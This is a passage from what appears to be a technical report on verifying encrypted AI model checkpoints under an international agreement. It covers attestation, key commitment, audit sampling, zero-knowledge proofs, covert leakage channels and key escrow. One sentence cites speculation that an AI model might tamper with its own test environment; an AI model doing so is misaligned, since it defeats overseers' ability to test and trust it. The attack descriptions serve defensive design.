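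| P has started a different program | The measurement is d150 | The comparison with each side's own build |

If V replaces P's key, all of V's checks still pass, and V has no reason to report the change. P therefore can't rely on V, or on a service that V controls, to check the keys. If someone adds a third key, P and V each still find their own key in the right place, so software that only looks for its owner's key would approve the list.

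To carry out a replay, P could save a correct statement on Monday, restart the gateway on Tuesday with a different list of keys, and send V Monday's statement. The signature would be genuine and the listed keys would be correct, so V could detect the replay only by checking the nonce. The gateway signed Monday's statement before V chose Tuesday's nonce, so the statement wouldn't contain it.

The gateway signs one statement containing both nonces, so P and V can compare copies and confirm that they approved the same run. If it signed a separate statement for each party, the operator could restart the gateway in between, and each party might approve a list from a different run.

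The verification software must also trace AMD's signature back through a chain of certificates to AMD's root key. Asad and colleagues warn that a verifier should already have its own copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could substitute a false one during a download. AMD signs its reports with an elliptic-curve method, so anyone who could break that method could forge a report. This would be less damaging than a break in the wrapping of K, because forging a report years later can't open a file that left long ago.

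### Releasing secrets only to a checked device

The simplest way to make the gateway wait is to program it to start encrypting only after it receives signed approvals from both sides. The combined session key described earlier gives each party stronger control over when encryption starts. V withholds its random value r_V until the statement has passed every check, then sends it encrypted under the run key. Without r_V, the gateway can't calculate the agreed K.

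Using the run key also defeats a relay, in which P lets the real gateway sign the statement but has another machine receive the secrets. The other machine can't decrypt what V sends because it lacks the private half of the run key. This works only if the gateway's program keeps the private half secret, which the reviewers should also check.

Commercial systems already release secrets in a similar way. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which a machine's disk stays encrypted until the machine passes attestation. A key broker, a server that holds the disk's key, has the attestation checked with Intel and Nvidia, and the launch stops if the check fails. Two rivals would each want to run their own broker, holding only their own secrets.

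The same method applies at the neutral centre. P and V would each check a statement from the test machine, then encrypt their decryption keys under the run key in that statement, so that V doesn't send its key to a machine P controls.

A statement of this kind doesn't establish where the machine is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (*Proof of Cloud*, 2025) note that ordinary attestation covers what code is running but not whether the computer is in a building safe from physical attack. They propose tying attestation to evidence from a second security chip in the same chassis. That helps customers who trust the data centre's owner, but V doesn't trust the owner.

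### Nvidia's chips and the processor beside them

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how confidential computing works on Nvidia's H100. The H100's confidential computing depends on a confidential virtual machine, a sealed software environment on the Intel or AMD processor beside it.

Software in that environment checks the chip before using it. It collects five certificates that link the chip's signing key to Nvidia's root key, and checks with an Nvidia service whether any have been revoked. It then requests a signed report containing 64 measurement records and compares them with Nvidia's reference values. If everything matches, the user can switch the chip to its ready state. V could run this software itself, but couldn't rebuild the firmware to confirm the reference values.

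The results don't include anyone's data keys. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the check can establish, including whether the nonce and measurements match, secure boot is on and debugging is off. The list has no field for user-supplied keys. P and V could hash their key list into the nonce, but the chip signs any nonce it receives, so the signature wouldn't show that a program had loaded those keys.

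The key list must therefore go in the processor's report. The decentralised system described above also embeds the Nvidia chip's report in the Intel processor's report, so that one signature covers both. Intel recommends checking the two reports together, because the processor manages the data passing between the two devices. An attacker who has stolen the processor's signing key, as in the TEE.fail attack, can forge the combined report.

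Nvidia's own encryption keys have a different purpose from the parties' keys. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 and its driver establish one shared secret at startup and derive 44 session keys from it to protect traffic between the chip and the processor. Neither P nor V chooses these session keys. The parties' agreed keys are used only later, when the gateway encrypts the outgoing file.

Gu and colleagues also found that an attacker who controls the host computer could read some of the information that accompanies commands to the chip, and might be able to reorder or repeat commands. With protection switched on, 1,042 of the chip's control-register locations still returned non-zero values, which no public documentation explains. The software that moves model weights is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could not determine how well it protects the weights. They reported their findings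 to Nvidia.

### Many chips at once

The checkpoint is spread over many chips. In the H100's generation, the fast links between those chips stay unencrypted even in Nvidia's confidential mode, so someone who tapped them could read the weights without touching the gateway.

The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server containing eight B200 chips with the protection on and off. With it on, running a large model was about 1.5% slower on four chips and 3% slower on eight, while training was 10 to 13% slower. Badly configured software increased the slowdown to 30 to 40%. Encrypted copying between a chip and the processor ran at about 10 gigabytes per second. If all eight chips can copy at that speed at once, they could copy the checkpoint to the processor in about 13 seconds,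 much less than the 80 seconds it needs to leave the building. The paper did not test whether the protection withstands attack or measure traffic between servers, which a large training run depends on.

In the newest generation, Vera Rubin, a single rack holds 72 AI chips and 36 processors, and Nvidia says its confidential computing covers the whole rack. V would have to check all these parts and the switches that connect them. A valid report from each part isn't enough, since one report could come from a chip in another building while an altered chip does the work. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, listed this problem of binding separate parts among the industry's open challenges in the summary of a June conference talk.

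### Forming an encrypted cluster

The chips also need keys for sending the weights to one another and to the gateway. Petrie and Aarne propose a seven-step protocol for flexHEG devices, in which each chip's guarantee processor handles the keys.

1. Someone declares which devices may send data to which others, using a unique identity number for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this plan and lists the devices it has to send to.
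3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the connections or from a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key under each recipient's public key and sends out the results.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can also check that the sender has approval.
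7. They load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

The choice in step 3 determines who can interfere. A central authority sees every cluster before it starts work, and can limit how long a connection lasts or how much data it carries. Petrie and Aarne think these powers could be useful for international agreements. But the authority could also stop P's legitimate work, or hand out a false public key so that a chip sends its session key to the wrong machine. If P alone ran the authority, V would gain nothing from its approvals.

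With local tables, no outsider has to approve each job or learn how P arranges its chips. But there is no central record, and removing a stolen key means updating the table on every device. P and V could guard against false entries by adding the hash of the table to each device's signed statement. They could use the same safeguard with a central authority if it had to publish its list of keys in advance.

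Petrie and Aarne also expect central approval to reduce public-key cryptography in very large clusters. If each of 10,000 devices sent data to all the others, they would have to wrap session keys almost 100 million times. An authority could avoid much of this by distributing the session keys itself, but it could then read the traffic.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. If chip A sends data to B and C, an attacker who breaks into C gets A's key and can read what A sends to B. The attacker can also send B false data that appears to come from A. Petrie and Aarne suggest that A occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of what it has sent, so that B can detect the forgery. This doesn't stop the attacker from reading A's data, and B may already have used the false data by the time the signature arrives.

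A separate key for each pair would limit the damage, but 72 chips that all communicate would need 5,112 keys instead of 72, counting each direction separately. For the final transfer to the gateway, separate keys would require only one key per chip, since each chip has only one recipient. Some network switches also do calculations on the data passing through them, so they would need the keys and the same protection as the chips.

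### Between the check and the transfer

P could pass every check and then change the gateway before the checkpoint leaves. For example, P could restart it and run a program that sends the weights out under P's key alone. The restart destroys the old run key, so V will notice a new one the next time it asks for a statement, but the weights could already have been sent by then. V couldn't prevent this by withholding r_V, because the program doesn't need it.

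The chips that send the weights could close this gap by encrypting them under the gateway's run key and accepting a new run key only if both P and V approve it. A restarted gateway then couldn't read the weights without that approval. This requires chips that P can't reprogram, such as flexHEG devices, because with ordinary servers P could send the weights somewhere else.

Each update to the gateway's program changes its measurement, so both sides have to review and build the program again. A firmware update can also change the key that signs the statements, because AMD's processors derive that key from a secret in the chip and the firmware version. V's inspectors will have recorded only the old key, so V would have to trust AMD's certificate for the new one or send the inspectors back. Refusing all updates isn't safe, because old firmware may have known flaws. AMD's reports include the firmware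 versions, so V can reject any version below an agreed minimum.

The safest rule for changes to the parties' own keys is that the program accepts only one list of keys per run. Replacing a key then requires a restart and a new statement, which is inconvenient but prevents the list from changing unseen.

V can narrow the gap further by sending new nonces at unpredictable times and setting a short deadline for each reply. But if V sent a challenge every ten seconds, a gateway on a 100-gigabit link could still pass 125 gigabytes between challenges, an eighth of the checkpoint, and leaking the session key would take far less time.

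Repeated challenges also miss some attacks. AMD's measurement describes the program at launch. If P exploits a bug to take over the running program, the next report will still contain the correct measurement, and the program can go on reporting the agreed key list. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an AI model tampered with its own test environment, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That would require the system to keep measuring its software while it runs, not only at launch.

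The decentralised system repeats its checks throughout a machine's life and requires them to come from the same internet address. This makes it harder for a hardware provider to move a copied disk to another machine, but it would do little against P, which controls the network in its own building.

Another option is for the gateway to sign a short statement for each file, containing the hash of the ciphertext, the key list and the run key. The centre could then reject any file without one. This ties the check to the transfer, but only for files that P sends to the centre. The next section covers testing the ciphertext independently, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the gateway.

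### What the OpenMined pilots tested

The best-known trial of two organisations approving code together is the demonstration by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each organisation published a fake version of its confidential material in the same format as the original. A researcher used the fakes to write the test code, and staff on both sides reviewed the code and the rules for using the data. After both sides approved, the real material went over encrypted connections to a protected H100 server, which ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

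The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent almost 27 minutes reaching agreement. The "real" material was also public. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions.

The team wrote that the pilot was "not about the attestation process". It relied on Microsoft's and Nvidia's services to check the server, and nobody tried to cheat. It did not test a cluster of chips or hide the model's design from the other side. Half an hour of friendly review is also weak evidence of how long two rival states would need to search a gateway's program for deliberate flaws. Participants asked for something simpler, like the padlock icon in a web browser. That would suit companies that trust the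 browser's maker, but P and V would each have to build their own version.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a follow-up that used real secrets, in which outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, with unpublished questions. The test kept the weights hidden from the evaluators and the questions hidden from Google.

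Both sides may want to keep parts of their code secret in such a test. Trask and colleagues' solution is to let a party hide part of its code, while software confirms that the hidden part calls only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. In practice, Google's model used too many proprietary functions for this check to cover everything. AVERI, one of the evaluators, accepted the arrangement knowing that it couldn't inspect all the code.

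The trial fell short of the procedure above in two other ways. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, even though Google owned the model and ran the data centre, which would make it the Prover under a treaty.

A gateway should be easier to review than an AI evaluation, because encryption code needs no trade secrets and both sides can read all of it. The neutral centre will be harder to review because it has to run P's model code and V's tests together. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, said such methods would need large efficiency gains to work for frontier systems. The Blackwell measurements suggest that speed is no longer the main obstacle within a single server, and Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code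 review the bottleneck.

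## Testing the encrypted output

A signed statement about the gateway's keys is weak evidence if P has copied the identity key or taken over the running program. The ciphertext provides separate evidence, because both sides can keep a copy of everything that leaves the building and test it on their own equipment.

The neutral centre can test the encrypted checkpoint by unwrapping K with both private keys and decrypting the file. With AES-GCM, the usual encryption method, decryption without an error does not prove that the gateway encrypted the checkpoint under K and no other key.

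### One ciphertext, two files

AES-GCM uses the key and the nonce to generate a long string of random-looking bits, called the keystream, and XORs it with the file to produce the ciphertext. It also calculates a short tag from the ciphertext and the key. The recipient recalculates the tag and rejects the file if the two tags differ.

The tag protects against outsiders who don't know the key. Gueron points out in *Key Committing AEADs* that methods of this type were never meant to tie a ciphertext to one particular key. Someone who knows two keys can easily compute a ciphertext that passes the check under both.

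For example, suppose the ciphertext has two blocks, c1 and c2, and all results are remainders after division by 11. The tag is 4c1 + 2c2 + 5 under the first key and 9c1 + 3c2 + 1 under the second. A cheat who wants c1 to be 7 can solve for the c2 that makes the tags equal, which is 2, and both tags are then 4. The real tag is the same kind of sum with much larger numbers, so the cheat has to give up only one 16-byte block to make the tags match, however long the file is.

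Making both files meaningful takes more work. Each byte of ciphertext decrypts to one value under the first key and another under the second, and the cheat can control only one of the two. The contents of the two files therefore have to occupy different parts of the ciphertext, and each file needs a format that lets software skip the parts that decrypt to noise. *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment* (Albertini, Duong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this for PDF documents, Windows programs, medical images and other formats. The trick would probably work for checkpoints too, since a checkpoint's header can list where each set of weights begins and ends. A one-terabyte ciphertext could hold two models of about half a terabyte each.

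The cheat works only if whoever makes the ciphertext knows both keys at the time, so P can't do it through an honest gateway. But P could use a gateway it had taken over, or its own device in the row-of-devices design adapted from Simmons, to make the centre test a harmless model.

AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (2025) announced fixes for a related flaw in six of Amazon's encryption libraries. When users stored the wrapped data key in a separate file, an attacker might have been able to replace it with a different key. Double encryption has a similar layout, because the wrapped K travels alongside the checkpoint.

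### Key-committing encryption

The remedy is to send a public fingerprint of the key with the ciphertext. In one of Gueron's constructions, the sender hashes K twice, with a different label each time:

encryption key = H(K, label 1)

fingerprint = H(K, label 2)

The sender encrypts the file with the first value and attaches the second, the fingerprint. The recipient recalculates the fingerprint from its own copy of K and stops if it doesn't match the attached one. A cheater could make one ciphertext open under two keys only by finding two keys with the same fingerprint, which is infeasible with a sound 256-bit hash.

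The fingerprint adds little computing time or data. *Blockcipher-Based Key Commitment for Nonce-Derived Schemes* (Kampanakis, Halevi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate it with three extra AES operations per message. On an Intel server processor, this raised the time for a 32-byte message from 0.244 to 0.296 microseconds, and caused no measured slowdown for a one-megabyte message. If the gateway splits the checkpoint into 15,625 blocks of 64 megabytes and attaches a 32-byte fingerprint to each, the file grows by half a megabyte. *Efficient Schemes for Committing Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare and Hoang) describes versions of AES-GCM that commit to the key without lengthening the ciphertext.

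The weakest form of key commitment prevents a ciphertext from decrypting under two keys only when both use the same nonce, while the strongest fixes the key, nonce, header and message together. Kampanakis and colleagues estimate that breaking their method would take around 2^128 steps if the nonce has to be the same, but only about 2^64 if it can differ, which a state could manage. The difference disappears if the nonce is part of the ciphertext. A gateway that numbers its blocks and uses the numbers as nonces should therefore write each number into the file, even though the recipient could work it out from the block's position.

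Key commitment has been slow to reach the official standards. NIST, the American standards agency, is revising its AES-GCM standard, but its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), issued in June, included no draft. Its questions cover tag lengths, nonce lengths and a new variant with larger blocks, but not key commitment, which is also missing from an earlier NIST list of planned changes. Gueron (2026), *Double Nonce Derive Key AES-GCM (DNDK-GCM)*, is one proposal that would add key commitment as an option. It is an individual Internet draft with no official standing, and was due to expire in September 2026 unless renewed.

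P and V can write a method into their agreement without waiting for a standard. Amazon has used key commitment in some products since 2020. Kampanakis and colleagues argue that their version uses only components the American government already approves.

Key commitment, however, relies on the recipient's software to check it, and P can skip that check at home. A dishonest gateway could still fill half the ciphertext with a second model, encrypted under a key that P knows, and attach a valid tag and fingerprint for K. The centre would see a working model and long stretches of noise. P would ignore the tag and fingerprint and decrypt those stretches with the key it knows. Key commitment therefore establishes which file officially counts as the contents, which matters in a dispute, but the centre also has to look for hidden contents. It could reject any checkpoint containing data that the model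 doesn't use. P might still hide a much smaller model in the least significant bits of the weights, where the changes would barely affect the test results.

### The "cast or audit" test

Electronic voting has a similar problem, because a voter can't tell by looking at an encrypted ballot whether the machine recorded the right vote. *Simple Verifiable Elections* (Benaloh, 2006) suggested letting voters test the machine, and *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing* (Benaloh, 2007) worked out the procedure.

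The machine encrypts the voter's choice and prints the encrypted ballot, or a hash of it, where the voter can't yet see it. The machine asks whether to cast the vote only after printing this. If the voter says yes, the machine signs the encrypted ballot. If the voter says no, the machine prints the ballot's contents and the random seed it used, so that anyone can repeat the encryption and compare the results. The voter then fills in a new ballot.

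The machine must commit to its output before the voter reveals whether they will check it. Benaloh estimates that even if voters audit only 1% of ballots, a dishonest machine is very unlikely to alter more than a few hundred without being caught. But a machine that can predict which voters won't audit can alter their ballots with little risk. For example, Benaloh describes a poll worker who uses two kinds of ballot card to signal to the machine which voters seem unlikely to check.

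This test applies most directly to the wrapped session key, because spare session keys are very easy to generate. The gateway could prepare 100 session keys, wrap each one for P and V, and publish a hash of all 100 packages. P and V would then jointly pick one package at random for the checkpoint, and the gateway would reveal the keys and random seeds for the other 99 so that both sides could repeat the wrapping and compare the results. A single bad package would go undetected only if it was the one picked, a 1% chance. With 10,000 packages, the chance would be 0.01%.

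The draw has to come after the hash, and neither side should control it alone. The two sides can use the commit-and-reveal method described earlier for joint keys. They should also count any crash between the draw and the opening as a failed test, since otherwise P could keep restarting the gateway until the draw was favorable.

### Spot checks on the file

The encrypted weights need a different test, because P can't throw away the blocks that someone opens. The gateway would publish a hash of each of the 15,625 encrypted blocks. P and V would then draw 300 of them at random, and a checking machine would encrypt the original weights for those blocks again under the agreed key. The hashes of the resulting blocks should match the published ones.

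If x of f blocks are wrong and the parties open c of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong block is

1 − (f − x)/f × (f − 1 − x)/(f − 1) × … × (f − c + 1 − x)/(f − c + 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next block drawn is also a good one. This formula comes from Ateniese and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, who study how a customer can check that a storage company still has an intact copy of a large file. With 300 of the 15,625 blocks open, it gives these results:

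| Wrong blocks | Share of the file | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 62% |
| 156 | 1% | 95% |
| 7,812 | 50% | Almost 100% |

Ateniese and colleagues conclude that plain sampling is unsatisfactory when only a few blocks are bad. For a 95% chance of finding a single wrong block, the parties would have to open 14,844 blocks, which is 95% of the file.

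How much this matters depends on P's goal. If P wants to read the checkpoint by having some of the blocks encrypted under its own key, a single block is almost useless because P needs most of the weights. Opening ten blocks would have about a 99.9% chance of exposing a gateway that had substituted half the file. But if P wants K, one block is more than enough, because a gateway could hide K there and encrypt all the others correctly.

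Ateniese and colleagues add spare data from which the owner can rebuild a few damaged blocks, so small amounts of damage are harmless, and sampling catches larger amounts. In one simulation, with 12 spare blocks for every 128 and an audit of 1,137 blocks, an attacker had less than one chance in 100,000 of destroying data unnoticed. This would help P if it feared that V's equipment might spoil the file. It doesn't help with a leaked key, because rebuilding an altered block doesn't make the information it revealed secret again.

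### Where to open the blocks

Opening a block shouldn't expose the rest of the file. The gateway can derive a separate key for each block from K and the block's number, so disclosing one key reveals nothing about the others. Kampanakis and colleagues' method already derives the key for each message from a main key and the nonce.

The neutral centre is the easiest place to open blocks, since its machine has to read the weights anyway. Encryption takes so little computing power that the centre might as well check every block rather than a sample. It can also confirm that each block's key came from the agreed K.

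Sampling is more useful for files that don't go to the centre, such as a backup or a checkpoint being sent between two of P's own data centres. P could bring the weights for the 300 blocks into an isolated room on its site, like the one in Cankaya's hashing design. A machine that both sides had inspected would encrypt the weights again and report only whether the result matched the encrypted blocks. The 300 blocks contain 19.2 gigabytes, less than 2% of the checkpoint, so even if V's equipment copied them all, V would be far from having the model. The machine would also need the keys for those blocks and proof that they came from K. Otherwise a gateway could generate a new key for each block and still pass the test.

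P and V could also test the gateway with dummy files. P would send the gateway some weights it didn't mind revealing, and V would open the result. As Benaloh describes, the gateway could recognise a well-known public model as a test, because it sees the unencrypted weights. The dummies would therefore have to be unpublished models with no commercial value, and P would have to send them at the same times and through the same software as its real checkpoints. V also couldn't let P choose when to test, since P could warn the gateway.

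### Proofs that open nothing

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers call the technique verifiable encryption when the statement is about data encrypted under a particular public key. It could let V confirm, without seeing K, that the gateway wrapped the right K under the right public keys.

Takahashi and Zaverucha developed the verifiable encryption scheme in *Verifiable Encryption from MPC-in-the-Head* for a similar problem. A hardware security module exports a backup of a secret key, encrypted for a second module. The administrator can't see the key but wants to know that the backup contains the right one and that the intended device can decrypt it. Importing the backup into the second module would test this, but it may be expensive and puts the key on another machine.

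Their method has the gateway simulate a group of participants who work on a calculation together. A simple version has five steps.

1. The gateway splits K into three random shares, which together give K.
2. It simulates three participants, each with one share, who jointly carry out an AES calculation with K. It records what each participant would have seen.
3. It encrypts each share under the recipient's public key and publishes the results, with commitments to the three records.
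4. The checker picks one participant at random to stay secret, and the gateway opens the other two.
5. The checker encrypts the two open shares again, compares the results, and makes sure that both records fit the AES calculation.

Two shares reveal nothing about K, but the recipient can decrypt the third and combine it with the other two to recover K. A dishonest gateway might pass one round by luck, so the gateway has to repeat the procedure until passing every round by luck is no longer realistic. A hash can replace the checker in step 4, as in Schnorr's proof.

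The AES calculation connects the wrapped key to the file. The gateway publishes the encryption of a known block under K, and the proof shows that encrypting that block under the wrapped key gives the same result. Takahashi and Zaverucha recommend using two known blocks, because two different keys could encrypt a single block to the same result.

Takahashi and Zaverucha measured proof times and sizes for a 128-bit AES key wrapped with Kyber, the method that became ML-KEM. With the settings that give the shortest proof, the proof took 67 milliseconds to produce and 66 to check on an ordinary workstation. It was 22 kilobytes long, and the wrapped key was 13 kilobytes. Other settings cut each time to about 12 milliseconds but nearly doubled the sizes. Using two known blocks at most doubles the time and the length of the proof. A 256-bit key and a second layer of wrapping would increase them further.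 They didn't test either, but even ten times the measured time would be negligible compared with the time the checkpoint takes to leave the building.

Proving the encryption of the whole checkpoint would take a great deal of computation. AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, so encrypting one terabyte takes 62.5 billion AES operations. For one operation, Takahashi and Zaverucha cite a 9.9-kilobyte proof that took under 20 milliseconds to produce. At that rate, the proof for the full file would take about 40 years on one processor core, or 35 hours on 10,000 cores, and would be about 620 terabytes long. Checking the proof would take about as long as producing it. A proof designed for large files could share some of the work between blocks, and other kinds of proof are much shorter, though many rest on stronger assumptions. No benchmark for a file of this size appears to exist.

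Such a proof would also have to show that the plaintext matched an earlier commitment, such as a hash of the weights, because any string of bits decrypts to something under any key. If the gateway encrypted the weights under P's key, V could decrypt the ciphertext with K and get noise, and the ciphertext would still be the encryption of that noise under K. Proving the match is even more demanding. Takahashi and Zaverucha put a proof for the common hash SHA-256 at 100 to 200 kilobytes, and hashing the checkpoint takes nearly 16 billion steps.

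Proofs are currently practical for the wrapped session key but not for the terabyte file. V could demand a proof for K before the file leaves and rely on the centre to check the file's blocks when they arrive. Neither step would reveal whether the gateway had also sent K to someone else.

### Hidden messages in correct ciphertext

A gateway can use the right keys, pass all these tests and still leak K if it can choose any part of what it writes. The same concern applied to Simmons's treaty sensors, but the host could read their data.

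Nonces offer the most room for hidden data. AES-GCM normally uses a 12-byte nonce, and many systems choose it at random. A gateway could encrypt K under a key that P knows and send the result as three nonces that look random. The checkpoint's 15,625 nonces have room for nearly 6,000 copies of K. Padding, the filler that some formats add to reach a standard length, can also carry hidden messages.

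Signatures can also leak K, though more slowly. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so one message has many valid signatures. A gateway could sign the same statement repeatedly until the last eight bits of the signature matched the next eight bits of K. This takes about 256 attempts on average, and 32 such signatures would carry all of K.

The simplest defence is to leave no choice in the nonces, padding or headers. If the nonce has to be the block's number, starting from zero for each new K, anyone can check the nonces without a key. Gueron's 2026 draft allows counters as nonces, although it is designed mainly for random ones. AES-GCM needs no padding, because the ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, and the parties can fix every header's contents in advance.

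Signatures are harder to fix because the rules can require the signer to derive its random number from the message and the private key, but an outsider can't tell from the signature whether it did. Some methods, including certain forms of RSA, allow only one valid signature per message, but a quantum computer could forge those signatures. Another option is a separate signing chip that receives only hashes. It never holds K, so it couldn't leak it, but it could still leak the device's identity key.

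Where the encryption does need randomness, P and V can supply it together. ML-KEM calculates each wrapped key from a 32-byte random seed. The gateway could get that seed by hashing secret contributions from P and V, as it combines r_P and r_V to get K. After unwrapping K, the centre could repeat the calculation to check that the gateway used the agreed seed. But this check comes too late to prevent a leak, because P may have read the hidden message when the file left the building.

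A second device can remove hidden messages before they get out. The threshold keys described earlier allow this because anyone can refresh the wrapping without knowing K. In the earlier example modulo 23, the joint public key was 6 and the gateway sent 2^5 = 9 along with the masked key. If K is 10, the masked key is 10 × 6^5 = 20. The second device picks a random exponent, say 3, and multiplies the first number by 2^3 and the second by 6^3, which turns the pair (9, 20) into (3, 19). The private key 9 still recovers K, because 3^9 = 18 and 10 × 18 = 19, but any message the gateway hid in its choice of exponent is gone.

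The second device now has the freedom to choose, but it can't leak K because it doesn't have K. V should build or choose this device, since V loses if K reaches P. The device can also hold packets briefly and release them at a steady rate, which removes messages hidden in their timing.

Refreshing doesn't work with ML-KEM, because the recipient's software detects any change to the wrapped key and won't recover the right K. The parties could put an older wrapping method inside a post-quantum layer, but the outer layer would then need a jointly chosen seed. Even if every field is fixed, a gateway could signal by crashing at particular moments. Each crash can carry only a few bits, so the parties would see a long series of failures before P had the whole key.

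### Comparing independent gateways

Two or three gateways running in parallel could catch a bad output before it left the building. As Gueron notes, AES-GCM encryption is deterministic, so the same key, nonce, header and message always give the same ciphertext and tag. P and V could each build a gateway and load both gateways with the same weights, the same r_P and r_V, and the same seeds for wrapping, so the outputs should be identical bit for bit. A comparator, a simple device that checks one stream against the other, would release each block only if the two streams matched.

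Comparing the two gateways' outputs would stop a wrong key, an extra wrapped copy of K or a message hidden in the nonces, unless both gateways had the same fault. It would also restrict V's gateway, whose output can pass the comparator only if P's gateway has written exactly the same thing. This matters because V's gateway handles unencrypted weights, which P would normally never let equipment built by V do. The comparator handles only ciphertext, and each side could build its own and connect the two in series.

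With two gateways, any disagreement halts the transfer, and the parties can't tell from the outputs alone which machine is at fault. They can repeat the encryption safely, because an honest repeat gives the same result. A third gateway, perhaps from a neutral country, would help identify the faulty one. The parties would then have to decide whether to require all three outputs to match or accept any two that do. If each gateway is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others, the first rule would stop transfers about 3% of the time and the second only 0.03%. But under the second rule, P could send whatever it liked if it controlled both its own gateway and the neutral one. Two rivals should probably insist that their own two gateways always agree and use the third only to settle disputes.

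The gateways also have to be independent in practice. If both contain the same security chip or encryption library, they can share a flaw, as the smart cards with Infineon's faulty library did. Petrie and Aarne think companies other than the chip maker may be able to build a guarantee processor by modifying a network card. P and V could then use different suppliers, but added hardware may be easier for an attacker to disconnect than circuits inside the AI chip.

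The comparison makes the output more trustworthy, but its main drawback is that each gateway has to hold K, which gives a thief more machines to attack. P designed one of the gateways and could have built it to store K for later or send it out by radio, and the comparator wouldn't detect either. V would therefore have to inspect and seal P's gateway as carefully as if it were the only one, and P would have to do the same with V's.

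Encrypting the data in layers avoids part of this problem. V would supply two devices to add the outer layer, so no device of P's design would hold V's session key. The two devices would come from different makers, with a comparator between them and the exit. Both would still need key-erasing enclosures, because they would be in P's building.

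## Holding, releasing and replacing the keys

After the gateway encrypts the checkpoint, P keeps one copy of the file and sends another to the neutral centre. Neither party can open either copy alone. P's access to its model then depends on who holds the keys and how well they look after them.

### Release after the tests

Harack and colleagues outline a scheme in which V hands over its key only after the tests are finished. With the wrapping described earlier, release would take four steps.

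1. P and V each send the centre's test machine what it needs to remove their layer of encryption.
2. The machine opens the file, compares its hash with the one the gateway recorded, and runs the tests.
3. If the model passes, V gives P the decryption key for that file.
4. P removes V's layer and then its own from the copy it kept. V never sees the weights.

The key in step 3 has to work for that file only. Suppose a training run saves 200 checkpoints and the gateway wraps all 200 session keys under the same V public key. If V released the private key after the first test, it would remove its layer from the other 199 files as well. V can avoid this by making a new key pair for every file.

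With nested wrapping, V can also keep its private key and remove the outer layer of Enc_V(Enc_P(K)) itself. It then sends P the result, Enc_P(K), which only P can open and which does not help decrypt any other file. V has to protect only one private key instead of 200, but a thief who stole that key could remove V's layer from every wrapped key. With a combined session key, V reveals r_V, the random value it chose for the file being opened.

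Harack and colleagues add that P can destroy its private key once it has recovered the model. If P also erases K, no one can decrypt copies of the ciphertext held elsewhere, including V's.

P also needs to know in advance that V's key will work, since V might have lost the private key or never had it. P can test this by encrypting a random number under V's public key and asking V to return a hash of that number. V should answer such requests only before the gateway has encrypted anything. Otherwise P could send V the wrapped session key and claim it was a test. Returning a hash instead of the number also protects V, because a hash of Enc_P(K) wouldn't help P.

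For a combined session key, V can publish a commitment to r_V beforehand. The gateway checks r_V against the commitment on receipt and includes the commitment in its signed statement, so P would recognise a false value at once. The best evidence comes later, if the centre's machine opens the file using V's key. This shows that the key works, and P can compare ciphertext hashes to confirm that its own copy is the same file. These checks do not prevent V from refusing to hand over the key.

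### What V can gain by refusing

By withholding the key, V gives P a reason to clear up inconsistent test results. But V could also withhold it to demand something unrelated, such as a trade concession, using an open question as an excuse.

The most V can extract is roughly what P would lose by doing without the model. Suppose the training run cost $500 million and took 90 days. P still has the data, the code and whatever it learned the first time, so a second run should need less preparation. P would weigh V's demand against the cost of that run and the three-month delay. If models are improving quickly, the delay may hurt P more than the expense, and V can cause delay without formally refusing.

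This assumes that P no longer has the weights. If they are still in its chips' memory when P leaves the agreement, P can break into its own hardware and copy them. V's leverage therefore depends on the hardware erasing the readable weights after the export, and on V having good evidence that it did.

Fear of retaliation may restrain the Verifier. Harack and colleagues note that under some agreements each state is both Prover and Verifier. A state that held its rival's model hostage could expect the same treatment. The threat is weaker if one side has many valuable models awaiting tests and the other has few.

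V could also destroy the model by accident. If P and V each had a 5% chance of losing their key before release, and neither kept a backup, the chance of losing the model would be almost 10%.

### Escrow, deadlines and shared custody

Other people can hold V's key, or parts of it, to reduce these risks. Each arrangement gives somebody new power over the model.

| Remedy | How it works | Who gains power | Main weakness |
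|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral escrow | A third party holds a copy of V's key and releases it on agreed terms | The third party, and anyone who can put pressure on it | A thief has one more place to look |
| Threshold release | Several holders have shares, and a set number of them can release the key | Holders who belong to neither side | Enough holders acting together can release it early |
| Deadline | A date settles the matter if V has not given a valid reason for refusing | P if silence means release, V if silence means refusal | Somebody still has to hold the key |
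| Backup shares | V splits a spare copy among its own officials or sites | Nobody new, if V appoints every holder | V can still refuse |

With escrow, P has to know that the third party has the right key. V could prove this with the verifiable encryption described earlier.

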